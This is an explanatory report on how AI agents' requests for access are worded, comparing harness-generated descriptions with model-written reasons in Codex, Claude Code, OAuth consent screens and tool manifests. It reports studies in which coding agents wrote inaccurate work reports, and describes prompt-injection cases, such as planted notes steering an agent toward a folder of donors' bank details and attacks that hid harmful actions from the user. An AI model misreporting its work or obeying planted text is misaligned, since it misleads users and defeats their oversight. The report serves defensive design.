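# System-generated descriptions and model-written reasons in AI agents' requests for access

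## Who writes the text in an agent's request for access?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software, called the harness, carries them out. The model produces only text, so it can read files, run commands or send email only through the harness. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, performs the actions requested in it, returns the results, and repeats until the work is done. Because the reply only requests actions, the harness can refuse them or ask a person first.

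Many harnesses run the agent's commands inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and programs those commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, the agent works without interruption while a task stays inside the boundary, and stops to ask when the task needs something beyond it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the rules about asking separately from the boundary itself because either can fail alone. For example, a cautious approval rule cannot stop a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

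The user sees the request as an approval prompt, a screen or message where they can accept or refuse it. Accepting creates an access grant, which permits the agent to do something it otherwise could not. A grant may cover one action, or it may be a standing permission, which covers later actions without a new prompt.

The prompt can contain a system-generated description, which the harness computes from the request by fixed rules, without using a model. It can also contain a model-written rationale, in which the agent states what it wants and why. The two can appear a line apart on the same screen, but they deserve different amounts of trust.

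For many tasks, nobody can settle all of an agent's access before it starts. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of debugging, where no one knows beforehand which files or logs the agent will have to read, change or run. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. A broad access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one project takes only two tools, both read-only. A token limited to those two would not be enough for the next job, which might be repairing a failed build. So the agent either starts with more access than it needs or has to ask for more later, and each request takes some of the user's attention.

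### One prompt, line by line

Suppose someone at a charity asks an agent to read a year of survey responses and write a two-page summary. The sandbox lets the agent write only in the survey project's folder. Halfway through, the agent reads the project notes and learns that finished summaries go in a shared reports folder, which is outside the area where it can write. An approval prompt appears.

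| Text in the prompt | Source of the words |
|---|---|
| The agent is asking to write outside its sandbox. | Harness, a fixed sentence |
| Folder: /shared/reports and everything inside it. Create, change and delete files. | Harness, computed from the request |
| Lasts until this session ends. | Harness, from the kind of grant on offer |
| Tool: Save Report | Tool server |
| Reason given by the agent: "I need this to save the summary." | The label is the harness's; the quoted sentence is the agent's |
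| Allow / Refuse | Harness |

The folder line comes from both the model and the harness. The model picked /shared/reports when it made the request. The harness copied that path and added, from its own rules, that write access there includes changing and deleting files. Because the harness controls how the prompt describes the request but the model controls what the request is for, the line can be accurate even when the request is badly chosen.

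The tool's name, "Save Report", comes from yet another author, whoever wrote the tool server. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent and supplies their names and descriptions, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting the two. Servers can also attach hints about a tool's behaviour, for instance that it only reads. In a post on those hints, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it. The standard requires harnesses to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The post treats false titles as less serious, because a false title is at worst a bad display name. That seems to understate the risk in an approval prompt, where a tool called Save Report that also emailed the report to a stranger would show the user its author's reassuring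 wording just as they decide. In the original discussion of the hints, Basil Hosmer wanted harnesses to ignore even titles from untrusted servers.

In the example, the harness runs the tool server inside the sandbox, so the line about the folder is true whatever the tool is called. If the server ran on another company's computers, the harness could describe little beyond the call it sent.

The invented prompt puts the agent's sentence on a separate labelled line. Designers can also let the agent write all the text. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compare a card that the agent narrates with one that trusted code builds from the tool call, with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. They point out that on the narrated card, the user approves a description and never sees the call. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) considers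 it normal for coding agents to narrate their own approval dialogs, though products differ in how much of the raw request they show beside the narration.

### What the user has to decide

The user at this prompt faces four questions: what the grant permits, how long it lasts, what could follow from it, and why the agent needs it. People who work with agents seem to weigh these questions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these 107, 81.3% were more likely to grant access with clear bounds, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. 69.2% were less willing to grant access when a request involved deletion, and 67.3% when it did not fit the task. These are self-reports, and people may behave differently after answering dozens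 of prompts in a day.

The harness can compute what the grant permits and how long it lasts, because it enforces both. When the user clicks Allow, the harness adds /shared/reports to its list of writable folders, and it removes the entry when the session closes. It can generate the text on the screen from that same entry. The user may still have to find out what counts as the end of a session. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in early summer 2026. They found that old sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, stayed in the app's history and kept their earlier permissions when a user reopened them.

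What could follow is harder, because consequences depend on things outside the request. Perhaps the charity's web server publishes whatever lands in /shared/reports each night. Nothing in the agent's request mentions that, and the harness has no way to look it up. Real cases have the same shape:

- *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an account of a system for scientific computing, explains why its agents must always ask before writing outside the user's project folders. Certain files elsewhere, such as the agent's own configuration, could change what the agent may do afterwards.
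- A prompt for the short command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes.
- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The tool and the recipient are both in order. Several steps earlier, though, the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows, and the user had said that only totals could go out.

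A harness that records where each file's contents came from could catch the invoice case, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks data this way. This tracking would not help with the charity's web server. How many of the consequences a harness can compute depends on how much information about its surroundings its makers have built in, which is usually not much.

The harness has no record of why the agent needs the access. It has the agent's request and can display the user's original instruction word for word, but the inference that this folder is necessary for that instruction took place in the model. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar gap in traditional security logs, which mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and leave the security team to work out why. OpenAI also logs the user's prompts and the agent's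 tool activity, which gives investigators more to reason from, though they still have to work out the reason themselves. At an approval prompt, that reasoning can come from the agent, which can state a reason, or from the user, who can judge whether the request makes sense for the task.

### Fidelity and comprehension

A description has fidelity if it matches what the harness will permit or execute. Comprehension is whether the user understands what the description means for them. The charity's prompt can have either of these without the other.

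The folder line has fidelity, since the harness will let the agent create, change and delete files anywhere in that folder. The user can still misjudge the grant, even though every word on the screen is true. A user who thinks of "reports" as this year's reports may not realise that the folder also holds the signed accounts of the past ten years, or that the agent could now overwrite them.

The line could instead read "Add the summary to your reports," which almost anyone would understand to mean one new file in a familiar place. If the harness then gave the agent access to the whole folder for the rest of the session, the user would have understood the description completely but approved only the new file.

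Better engineering can largely ensure that a prompt presents an action accurately, but comprehension also depends on the reader. Weng proposes building prompts from the intercepted action and compares this design to a hardware wallet, a device that displays a payment before its owner signs it. Such a mechanism can guarantee faithful presentation, but finding out whether people understand what they see requires experiments with people. Hossain and colleagues tested comprehension with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four prompt designs. Participants answered 57.1% of the questions correctly with a conventional short description and 67.9% when the prompt also included the exact arguments of the tool call. The size of the gain is uncertain because the groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, but even participants who saw the exact arguments got about a third of the answers wrong.

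### Why authorship matters even when the agent is honest

Even an agent that is on the user's side, with no aim except finishing the summary, can describe its request misleadingly. It might ask for access to all of /shared/reports when the summary belongs in one subfolder, and sincerely explain that it needs to save one file. That explanation would be true, but it would leave out that the request covers the whole folder.

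Evidence on this comes mostly from a related kind of text, the reports that coding agents write about work they have finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports against records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them, even though no attacker was involved. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that, across 5,851 sessions with real developers, an agent's account of its work referred to about one action in eleven, though some omission is expected in a summary. A request for access is shorter than a work report and concerns a single step, which probably makes it easier to get right. But the same models write both, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of the 115 respondents doubted the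 actions that agents claimed to be taking.

Harnesses also make mistakes. One of Joshi's requirements is that a harness should let a command run without asking only if it interprets the command exactly as the computer will, and he reports that his own harness does not yet meet it. But a harness's mistakes are easier to find and correct than a model's. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so a tester can find it and a programmer can correct it for all users at once. Because a model writes a new sentence for each request, testing earlier sentences gives only a statistical estimate of how reliable new ones will be.

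Someone else can cause such errors deliberately through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that redirects it away from the user's instructions. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that most of those with a stated threat model treat the agent as the adversary. They do so because of prompt injection or ordinary error, without assuming that the agent is malicious.

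Suppose the charity's project notes contained such planted text. The agent might then ask for a different folder, one that holds donors' bank details, and give the same reason as before: "I need this to save the summary." The folder line would change, because the harness computes it from the request. But an attacker who can influence the request can also influence the reason, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the request is sound. Joshi therefore wants the harness's warning to come before the agent's words, because an agent can give a calm reason for a dangerous command.

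How often injection works varies considerably between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. The competition's definition of success bears directly on approval prompts. An attack had to cause a harmful action, and the agent's final message had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. In total, 8,648 attempts met both conditions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published that October covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust.

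## What do coding agents show when they ask for more access?

Coding agents run into sandbox limits during ordinary work, such as when they install a package or run a test that writes to a system folder. Requests from OpenAI's Codex put the agent's reason and the command in separate fields. Anthropic's Claude Code separates the two less clearly, and its prompt has changed several times since the summer of 2026.

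### How Codex asks to leave its sandbox

When Codex runs on a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent's commands can by default write only in the current project and in temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and they have no network access. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. The guide is undated but mentions version 0.115, which OpenAI had released by March 2026.

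To run a command without the limits, the model makes an escalation request. It submits the command with the setting `require_escalated` and fills in a text field called `justification`. It may also propose a `prefix_rule`, a standing permission for later commands that begin with the same words.

OpenAI instructs the model to write a short question in the `justification` field, such as whether the user wants to allow the action, and not to message the user before making the request (daniel-oai, *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures*, 2026). The question is therefore the only explanation the user gets, unless the conversation has already covered the matter.

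The instructions also affect whether a prompt appears. They tell the model to ask before running a destructive command that the user did not explicitly request, such as `rm`, which deletes files. The sandbox permits deletions inside the project, so a prompt before such a deletion may depend on the model following this instruction.

### Installing one dependency

The change by daniel-oai, dated 27 February 2026, began with a small test. A developer starts Codex in an empty folder and asks for a new program in the language Rust with one dependency, a package of other people's code called anyhow. Rust's package tool, Cargo, has to look up the package at index.crates.io, but the sandbox has no network access, so Cargo reports that it could not resolve the host, much as it would on a laptop with no Wi-Fi.

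Before the change, Codex could mistake this error for a temporary fault and stop without asking for access. The new instructions tell the model to treat the sandbox as a possible cause when a host lookup, package index access or download fails, and to rerun the command with an escalation request. daniel-oai estimates that this makes a request more likely but does not guarantee one.

The request therefore depends on the model's guess about why the command failed. The harness could show on the prompt whether the network was off for that command, because it has that information. The user would then know that the sandbox, not an outage, blocked the command.

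An escalation request for this case might look like this. The model fills in every row, and the question is OpenAI's own example.

| Part of the request | Possible content | Effect if the user agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `cargo build` | The command runs |
| Sandbox setting | `require_escalated` | It runs outside the sandbox |
| `justification` | "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?" | None |
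| `prefix_rule` | `["cargo", "build"]` | If the user saves it, later commands that start with these words run outside the sandbox without a prompt |

The question describes the agent's purpose accurately, but it mentions only installing dependencies. Outside the sandbox, `cargo build` can contact any server and change any file the user's account can change. It can also run code from the downloaded packages.

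The agent's reason is also phrased as a yes-or-no question, so a user can easily mistake it for the question that the buttons answer. The user says yes to installing dependencies, and the harness treats the answer as permission to run a command with no sandbox. Since `require_escalated` always means the same thing, the harness could add a fixed sentence to every such request, such as "This command will run without the sandbox's limits on files and network," which would be true whatever reason the model wrote.

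The wording may not matter much to many developers when the package is well known, because installing one is routine and they would do it outside a sandbox if they were working alone. It matters more when the package is unfamiliar or the user does not know that the sandbox was protecting anything.

Codex also lets the model ask for less access. *feat(core) Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions* (Hurd, February 2026) let the model keep a command inside the sandbox and request one extra permission, such as writing to a particular folder. On 8 March, *Add request permissions tool* (Mousseau, 2026) added a tool that lets a running agent ask for such permissions. The program that displays the prompt can grant just part of the request. The next day, *feat(core) Persist request_permission data across turns* (Hurd, 2026) added support for keeping these grants for the whole session.

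This kind of request is much easier to describe accurately. For example, the agent at the charity could ask to write in /shared/reports and stay inside the sandbox for everything else. The harness would print a short list of permissions and enforce that same list. With a full escalation, the only complete description is that the sandbox's limits no longer apply, and the user has to work out what the command might do without them.

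### What a saved rule covers

Users need to read standing permissions more carefully than single approvals, because they are accepting commands that nobody has written yet. Codex describes these permissions with prefixes. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, an undated guide to a feature the company still calls experimental, Codex compares a command with the rule word by word, starting from the first. The rule `["gh", "pr", "view"]` covers `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which also only displays a change but has an option between `pr` and `view`.

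If the agent joins simple commands in one line, Codex splits the line and checks each command separately, so a saved rule allowing `git add` does not also allow a deletion that follows it. If the line uses more complicated features, such as variables or redirection of output to a file, Codex treats the whole line as one command, which a rule for `git add` does not match. The user may then see a prompt for something that seemed to be covered already, which is a nuisance but errs on the safe side.

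Suppose the agent in the dependency case proposes `["cargo", "build"]`. If the user saves this rule, every later `cargo build` runs outside the sandbox. A proposal of `["cargo"]` would also cover `cargo run`, which runs whatever program the project contains. Codex can show either rule exactly as it will apply it. But the model chose how much access to request, as it did with the folder in the charity's prompt, so a rule can be displayed accurately and still be broad.

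OpenAI instructs the model to suggest a prefix that will spare the user similar requests in future, but warns it against very broad ones such as `["python3"]`. daniel-oai's text includes `["pytest"]`, a program that runs a project's tests, among its good examples. Since the agent can usually edit those tests, a saved rule for `pytest` comes close to letting it run any Python code outside the sandbox. OpenAI advises users to review a suggested prefix carefully before accepting it, but they would have to know what `pytest` does to see how much the rule allows.

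The prefix also doesn't show where the rule applies. When a user adds a command to the allowed list from the prompt, Codex writes the rule to a file in the user's settings, which it reads whenever it starts. A rule the user saves while working on a trusted project therefore also applies to the next project, including one downloaded from a stranger.

Codex's rules have a `justification` field, separate from the one in the escalation request. The rule's writer can use it to explain why the rule exists, and Codex may show that text in an approval prompt. A company's administrator might write "Viewing proposed changes is allowed with approval", and the agent might write something similar about its current task, so a prompt that shows either sentence should identify who wrote it.

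Permissions for files tend to name a folder or refer to files already on the screen. The troubleshooting guide *codex cao approval prompt troubleshooting* records a prompt from Codex 0.116.0 on 23 March 2026 with the choice "Yes, and don't ask again for these files". The user has to look back up the screen to see which files "these" refers to. The choice would be clear on its own if it included the file names or a folder path.

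For websites, both Codex and Claude Code use patterns in which an asterisk stands for varying text. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permissions mentions version 2.1.292, so it reflects the product in about November 2026. The patterns of the two products look alike but do not match in every respect:

| Pattern | Product | Covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Both | That address only | `api.example.com` |
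| `*.example.com` | Both | `api.example.com` and other subdomains | `example.com` itself |
| `**.example.com` | Codex | `example.com` and its subdomains | Other sites |
| `*` as an allow rule | Codex | Any public address that no rule denies | Local and private addresses, by default |

The pattern `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not example.com itself, though many people would probably read it as the whole site. That mistake is fairly harmless, because the main address stays blocked and the agent has to ask again. A worse mistake is to assume that one organisation controls every subdomain. GitHub, for instance, gives each user who publishes a website there a separate address under github.io, so a rule for `*.github.io` would let an agent contact pages written by anyone with an account.

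A list of domains can also differ from what Codex enforces. OpenAI explains that the list takes effect only when the `network_proxy` feature is on, and it is off by default. If the user has turned on network access for commands but not this feature, commands can reach any address, regardless of the list. When the feature is on, Codex blocks an allowed domain if it resolves to a private address. A prompt that copied its text from the list alone could therefore describe more or less access than commands actually have.

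In Claude Code, a rule that lets the page-fetching tool visit a domain also lets sandboxed commands contact that domain. A user who agrees to stop being asked about fetching pages from a site therefore also gives commands access to it, and commands can send data as well as fetch it.

### Claude Code's prompt

Anthropic's documentation shows an example of a prompt for a command in Bash, a program that runs typed commands. The prompt contains the phrase "Run the test suite", followed by the command `npm test` and a line stating that the command requires approval. The user can then choose from four answers: yes; yes, without being asked again for `npm test *`; yes, with a switch to auto mode; and no.

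Most of this is fixed text from the harness or a copy of the command. The exception is "Run the test suite", which the model probably wrote. The prompt doesn't label the phrase's author, but a fixed rule could hardly compose such a phrase for every possible command. The phrase describes what the command does and gives no reason for running it, so it fills the place where a user would expect a system-generated description. A user in a hurry could read it and skip the command below.

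The phrase for `npm test` is what any programmer would expect. But like `python3 setup.py`, the command depends on a file that the prompt does not show, here the project's settings file, to determine what runs.

The answer that stops future prompts gives the user more reliable information, because Claude Code generates the rule itself and offers this answer only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule by hand. When the agent joins several commands in one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. For example, if a user chooses this answer for `git status && npm test`, the saved rule covers only `npm test`, because `git status` only reads and needs no approval.

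Aider, another coding agent, also withholds some of the wider choices. According to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, an undated third-party description of Aider's code, the agent normally lets the user answer yes to all of a group of requests at once. When programmers have marked an action as needing an explicit yes, Aider removes that choice but still lets the user skip them all. This protects users from approving a batch of destructive actions with one key, but only if programmers have marked the right actions.

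Users still need some knowledge to read the rule in Claude Code's picture, `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, and the rule also covers plain `npm test` with nothing after it. It covers `timeout 30 npm test` too, because Claude Code ignores certain harmless words in front of a command before checking it. In a rule about file paths, however, a single asterisk matches only within one folder, and the user needs two to include subfolders.

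The rule also does not show how long it lasts. Permission for a Bash command is saved in a settings file and applies to every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history, whereas permission to modify files ends with the session. A user who has learned from file prompts that wider approvals are temporary could wrongly assume the same about commands. The repository limit still gives users more protection than Codex does, because a rule saved in one project does not apply in the next.

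According to the Claude Code release notes (Anthropic, 2026), the offer to switch to auto mode dates from 26 August 2026. In that mode, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and decides which to allow. The wording of the answer is accurate, but the prompt concerns one command, and this answer changes who will decide about most of the commands that follow. Selecting it takes a single keystroke, the same as approving `npm test` once.

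Some of the later changes made the prompts' text more exact:

- On 8 September, Anthropic reworded an option concerning the `.claude` folder, which holds the agent's settings. The option now states what it allows, which is editing files in that folder for the session.
- In September or October, a prompt for editing data in a published page became a card that shows how many documents the edit concerns and who can open the page.
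- On 30 October, Claude Code stopped letting users approve a recently blocked action that they could not read in full, even if the only obstacle was a short terminal window.
- On 3 November, it began asking before a web or shell action sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later Anthropic narrowed the check for shell commands and made it refuse the remaining cases without asking.

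The first of these corrected a mistake in the harness's own text. The card and the email check repeat the request and also give some information about its consequences, because Anthropic's programmers set up the harness to look up who can open a page and to recognise the user's address in a command.

In April 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's transcript, the running record of a session, to show certain multi-line commands in full. The October change applies a stricter version of the same idea to approval, since a user cannot give informed consent to part of a command that is hidden below the edge of the window.

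### Explanations on request

A complete command is of limited use to someone who cannot read it, and several products have offered explanations written by a model. *Shell Command Explanation Option* (Moon, April 2025) added an "Explain this command" choice to the terminal version of Codex. Users could select it at the approval prompt and read a detailed explanation before approving or refusing the command. The agent's own model wrote the explanation, which Moon presented as an advantage because it kept the quality and style consistent.

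Using the agent's own model to explain a command makes the explanation a weaker check on the request. If the agent has misunderstood one of the command's options, the model may well repeat the mistake in its explanation. The explanation would then agree with the agent's reason, and the user might treat it as a second opinion.

How much this matters depends on what the explaining model receives. If it receives only the command, text planted elsewhere in the project cannot influence it unless the command includes that text. The model can then explain what the command's options do, but not why the agent requested the command or what a script named in it contains. If the model receives the whole conversation, it can relate the command to the task, but anything that misled the agent may also mislead the model.

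Claude Code had a similar feature until 1 September 2026, when Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.257. According to Anthropic's guide to keyboard shortcuts, pressing Ctrl+E on a prompt for a command in Bash or PowerShell, its Windows equivalent, used to show a model-generated explanation. *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the removal as a breaking change, meaning one that may disrupt how people already work. The release notes give no reason for the removal, so it doesn't show that the explanations were inaccurate or unused.

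Some users want such explanations. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, asks for a fourth option, "Explain", in an undated forum post titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. It would explain each argument of the command, the order in which chained commands run, how the command serves the agent's current task, and what success or failure would look like. The user hopes to approve fewer "opaque one-liners" and to learn unfamiliar tools.

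The items on that list should come from different sources. A program that knows the shell's rules can work out the order of chained commands without a model, and it can flag a recursive deletion or a forced overwrite, which the post also asks for. The explanation of how the command serves the task is the agent's own reason for the request. If one model wrote all of this as a single paragraph, the user could no longer tell which parts follow from the command and which depend on the agent's claims.

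For now, the post's author asks the agent in the chat for explanations. This works for learning what a tool does, but it is a poor way to check a suspicious request because the answer comes from the agent that made the request.

### Requests that go to a reviewing model

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, also undated, describes how Codex users can choose to send eligible requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person. This changes only who reads the requests. The agent that does the work stays in the same sandbox and has to ask at the same points as before.

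The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It then approves or refuses the action and returns a rationale.

This gives the reviewer more information than a user gets from the prompt alone. In the dependency case, it could check that the user had asked for the package, that the failed command had tried to reach the package index, and that the new command was the same one. But the reviewer also reads tool results, so misleading text in them can reach it as well as the agent. OpenAI cautions that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially in adversarial situations, and that it sees only the actions for which the agent asks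 to cross a boundary.

The reviewer weighs the risk of an action against the user's authorisation. Under the policy OpenAI describes, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if no other rule forbids them, while high-risk actions also need enough evidence that the user wanted them. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

The Codex app shows the user each review as an item with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied". The item may also include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user had authorised the action. These labels are a model's judgements, though they look like measurements, so they deserve the same caution as the agent's own reason. They have a modest advantage over that reason because they come from an agent with a different job from the one requesting access.

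A user who disagrees with a refusal can open a list of recent denials and approve one. The approval covers only the exact action that the reviewer refused, for one retry in the same context. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes the user's decision into account but can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Claude Code's auto mode also leaves some decisions to the user. According to Anthropic, one such case is when the agent asks to write to a path inside the project that links to a folder elsewhere. Unless a saved rule already approves the write, Claude Code asks the user instead of letting the classifier decide. The prompt names the folder where the file would end up, which the path in the agent's request does not show.

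## What do OAuth scopes, manifests and CaMeL show the user?

A coding agent's permission prompts mostly concern commands on the user's own computer, and the harness supplies nearly all of the fixed wording. When an agent needs someone's email or calendar, the company that holds the account also has some control over access and writes its own description of it.

### How an OAuth consent screen gets its words

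OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an online account without handing over the password. It divides the access into scopes, which are named bundles that the service's own developers define. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, outline the sequence for a Google account. Suppose the agent at the charity has to put a meeting in the director's calendar:

1. The harness builds a web address that leads to Google and lists the scopes it wants. As *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* (2021) explains, OAuth puts these details in the address itself.
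2. The director's browser opens the address, and Google asks her to sign in.
3. Google looks up each scope and draws a page that describes it in Google's words.
4. If the director agrees, Google issues a temporary access token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to its later requests.
5. Google checks each request against the token's scopes.

The agent cannot edit the description because its request contains only the names of scopes, and Google's servers supply the wording for each. If planted text misled the agent into asking for a different scope, the page would describe that scope. This protects the director only if she operates the browser herself, since an agent in control of the browser could press the button for her.

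OAuth's standard request has no field where the agent can give a reason, so the consent page shows the user a system-generated description and nothing from the agent. The agent has to give any explanation in the conversation before the page opens.

### What one scope covers

Zhu and colleagues counted 17 scopes and 37 methods for Google Calendar, where a method is one operation that a program can ask for. In their reconstruction, the scope whose name ends in `auth/calendar` is at the top of the hierarchy, so it includes everything the narrower scopes allow. The director wanted one meeting added, but this scope would let the agent read and change events, and also change whole calendars and the lists that determine who else can see them.

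Some services divide access much more finely than others. Gmail has 10 scopes for 79 methods, while Slack, a workplace chat service, has 84 for 247. Slack's scopes can therefore describe a small request more exactly, but a large request produces a long list for the user to read.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises the standard because even a narrow scope describes a kind of operation, whereas a user's task implies a particular operation on particular data. If a director asks an agent to schedule one meeting on Tuesday in Google Calendar, the narrowest suitable scope still lets the agent create events on any day with any guests. Once the token exists, Google cannot distinguish the intended event from any other that the scope permits.

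*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that carries structured details of what a program wants to do. A service that supported it for calendars could show the director the actual meeting. *Beyond OAuth* proposes a separate system that derives permission for specific operations from the task. In the paper's tests, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call.

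### Asking for another scope during a task

MCP's authorization rules also build on OAuth. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MCP advises programs to start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. A server can refuse a call with OAuth's standard `insufficient_scope` error and name the scope that would be enough. The harness can then send the user back to the consent page and retry the call.

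In the calendar example, the agent might start with permission to read events and ask for permission to change them only when it is ready to add the meeting. The director is then more likely to see why it is asking. But the second page has the same general wording it would have had at the start and does not mention Tuesday's meeting.

The harness may also ask for a broader scope than the call needs. In the 517 Google services that *Incomparable Minima* examined, a method may accept any one of several scopes, and the developer chooses which to request. For example, a harness can add an event with a scope limited to events or with the broader `auth/calendar`. Google's page would describe either scope correctly, but if the harness requested the broader one, the page wouldn't mention the narrower one.

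*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts MCP servers with Android phones, where the operating system controls every app's access to the camera or location. Each MCP server has its own authorisation logic. Some servers check nothing. Many authorise once and store the result without tying it to the agent that asked, and a smaller number ask again when a different agent calls. If the server stores the result this way, a second agent could use access that the director granted with the first one in mind, and she would see no new prompt.

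### Calculating the smallest request

MiniScope takes the choice of scope away from the developer and the agent. The agent submits a plan, which lists the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. It minimises the sum

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if it requests scope v and 0 if it does not, on the condition that at least one requested scope covers each call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.

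Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would be simpler, but it can lead to requests for unnecessary scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are reachable through more than one branch of the hierarchy. A program can fetch a calendar's basic details with either `calendar.readonly` or `calendar.calendars.readonly`. If another call in the plan needs `calendar.readonly` anyway, asking for both lengthens the prompt without adding access.

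MiniScope builds its permission prompt from the short descriptions that each service publishes for its scopes. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the account's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the user's answer.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the next prompt is for full access to Gmail, including deleting messages. A user who wanted only a reply has a clear reason to refuse, whatever explanation the agent might give.

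The result of the calculation depends on how well MiniScope measures each scope's sensitivity. Google's scope for reading public events allows more methods than its scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks the public one as more sensitive, although most people would worry more about their private events. MiniScope also treats reading public events and reading the user's own events as equivalent, because the two scopes allow the same methods. *Incomparable Minima* adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the least sensitive set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie, the user sees only one and does not learn that there was an alternative.

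Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes, as a comparison with MiniScope. Proprietary models scored 70–83% and open-source models 20–34% on optimality, which measures agreement with MiniScope's own definition of the best answer. The test requests were invented by a model. It is more telling that the same calculation found six real connectors (ready-made links between assistants and services) with more access than they needed.

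### Manifests for tools on the user's computer

A tool server on the user's own computer often needs no OAuth scope. Many MCP servers run with the same access to files and the network as the agent that started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts such servers with capability manifests, machine-readable lists of the access each server declares it needs. The manifests are modeled on Android's permission system, where an app has to declare the permissions it may use.

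An AgentBound manifest has a short English description of the server and a list of entries from a fixed vocabulary, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files and `mcp.ac.network.client` for contacting other computers. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that writes documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for fetching web pages. The manifests list reading and writing files for the first server and network access for the second.

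These entries are too general to enforce sensibly, so the agent must turn them into specific permissions when it runs. The user sees consent dialogs and approves reading the project's folder, writing to its README file and contacting one documentation site. AgentBound then runs each server in a container, a closed-off environment that offers only what the user approved. If the agent requests something the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops the run.

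The server's developer therefore sets the outer limit, and the agent asks for something within it. In the dialog, the address of the documentation site is more useful than the general permission, because the user can compare it with the task. A prompt that mentioned only "network access" would look the same for most servers. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers, and 83.1% of the manifests included outgoing network access, while 74.1% included reading files.

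Developers are supposed to write the manifests, but Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them from each server's code. A user could therefore see an entry that has standard wording but was selected by a model. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about three quarters did not answer. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and a few discussions were still open.

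In a second, more reassuring comparison, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones matched on 96.5% of the individual entries. That figure is inflated because a typical server needs only a few of the possible capabilities, and correctly leaving one out counts as a match. But most of the errors were omissions. Under AgentBound, an omission stops the server from working and gives it no extra access, so the user is likely to notice.

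In one test reported in *AgentBound*, the description of a tool for telling the time contained text meant to change where a different tool sent payments. AgentBound's manifests could not prevent this, because neither server went beyond its permitted access.

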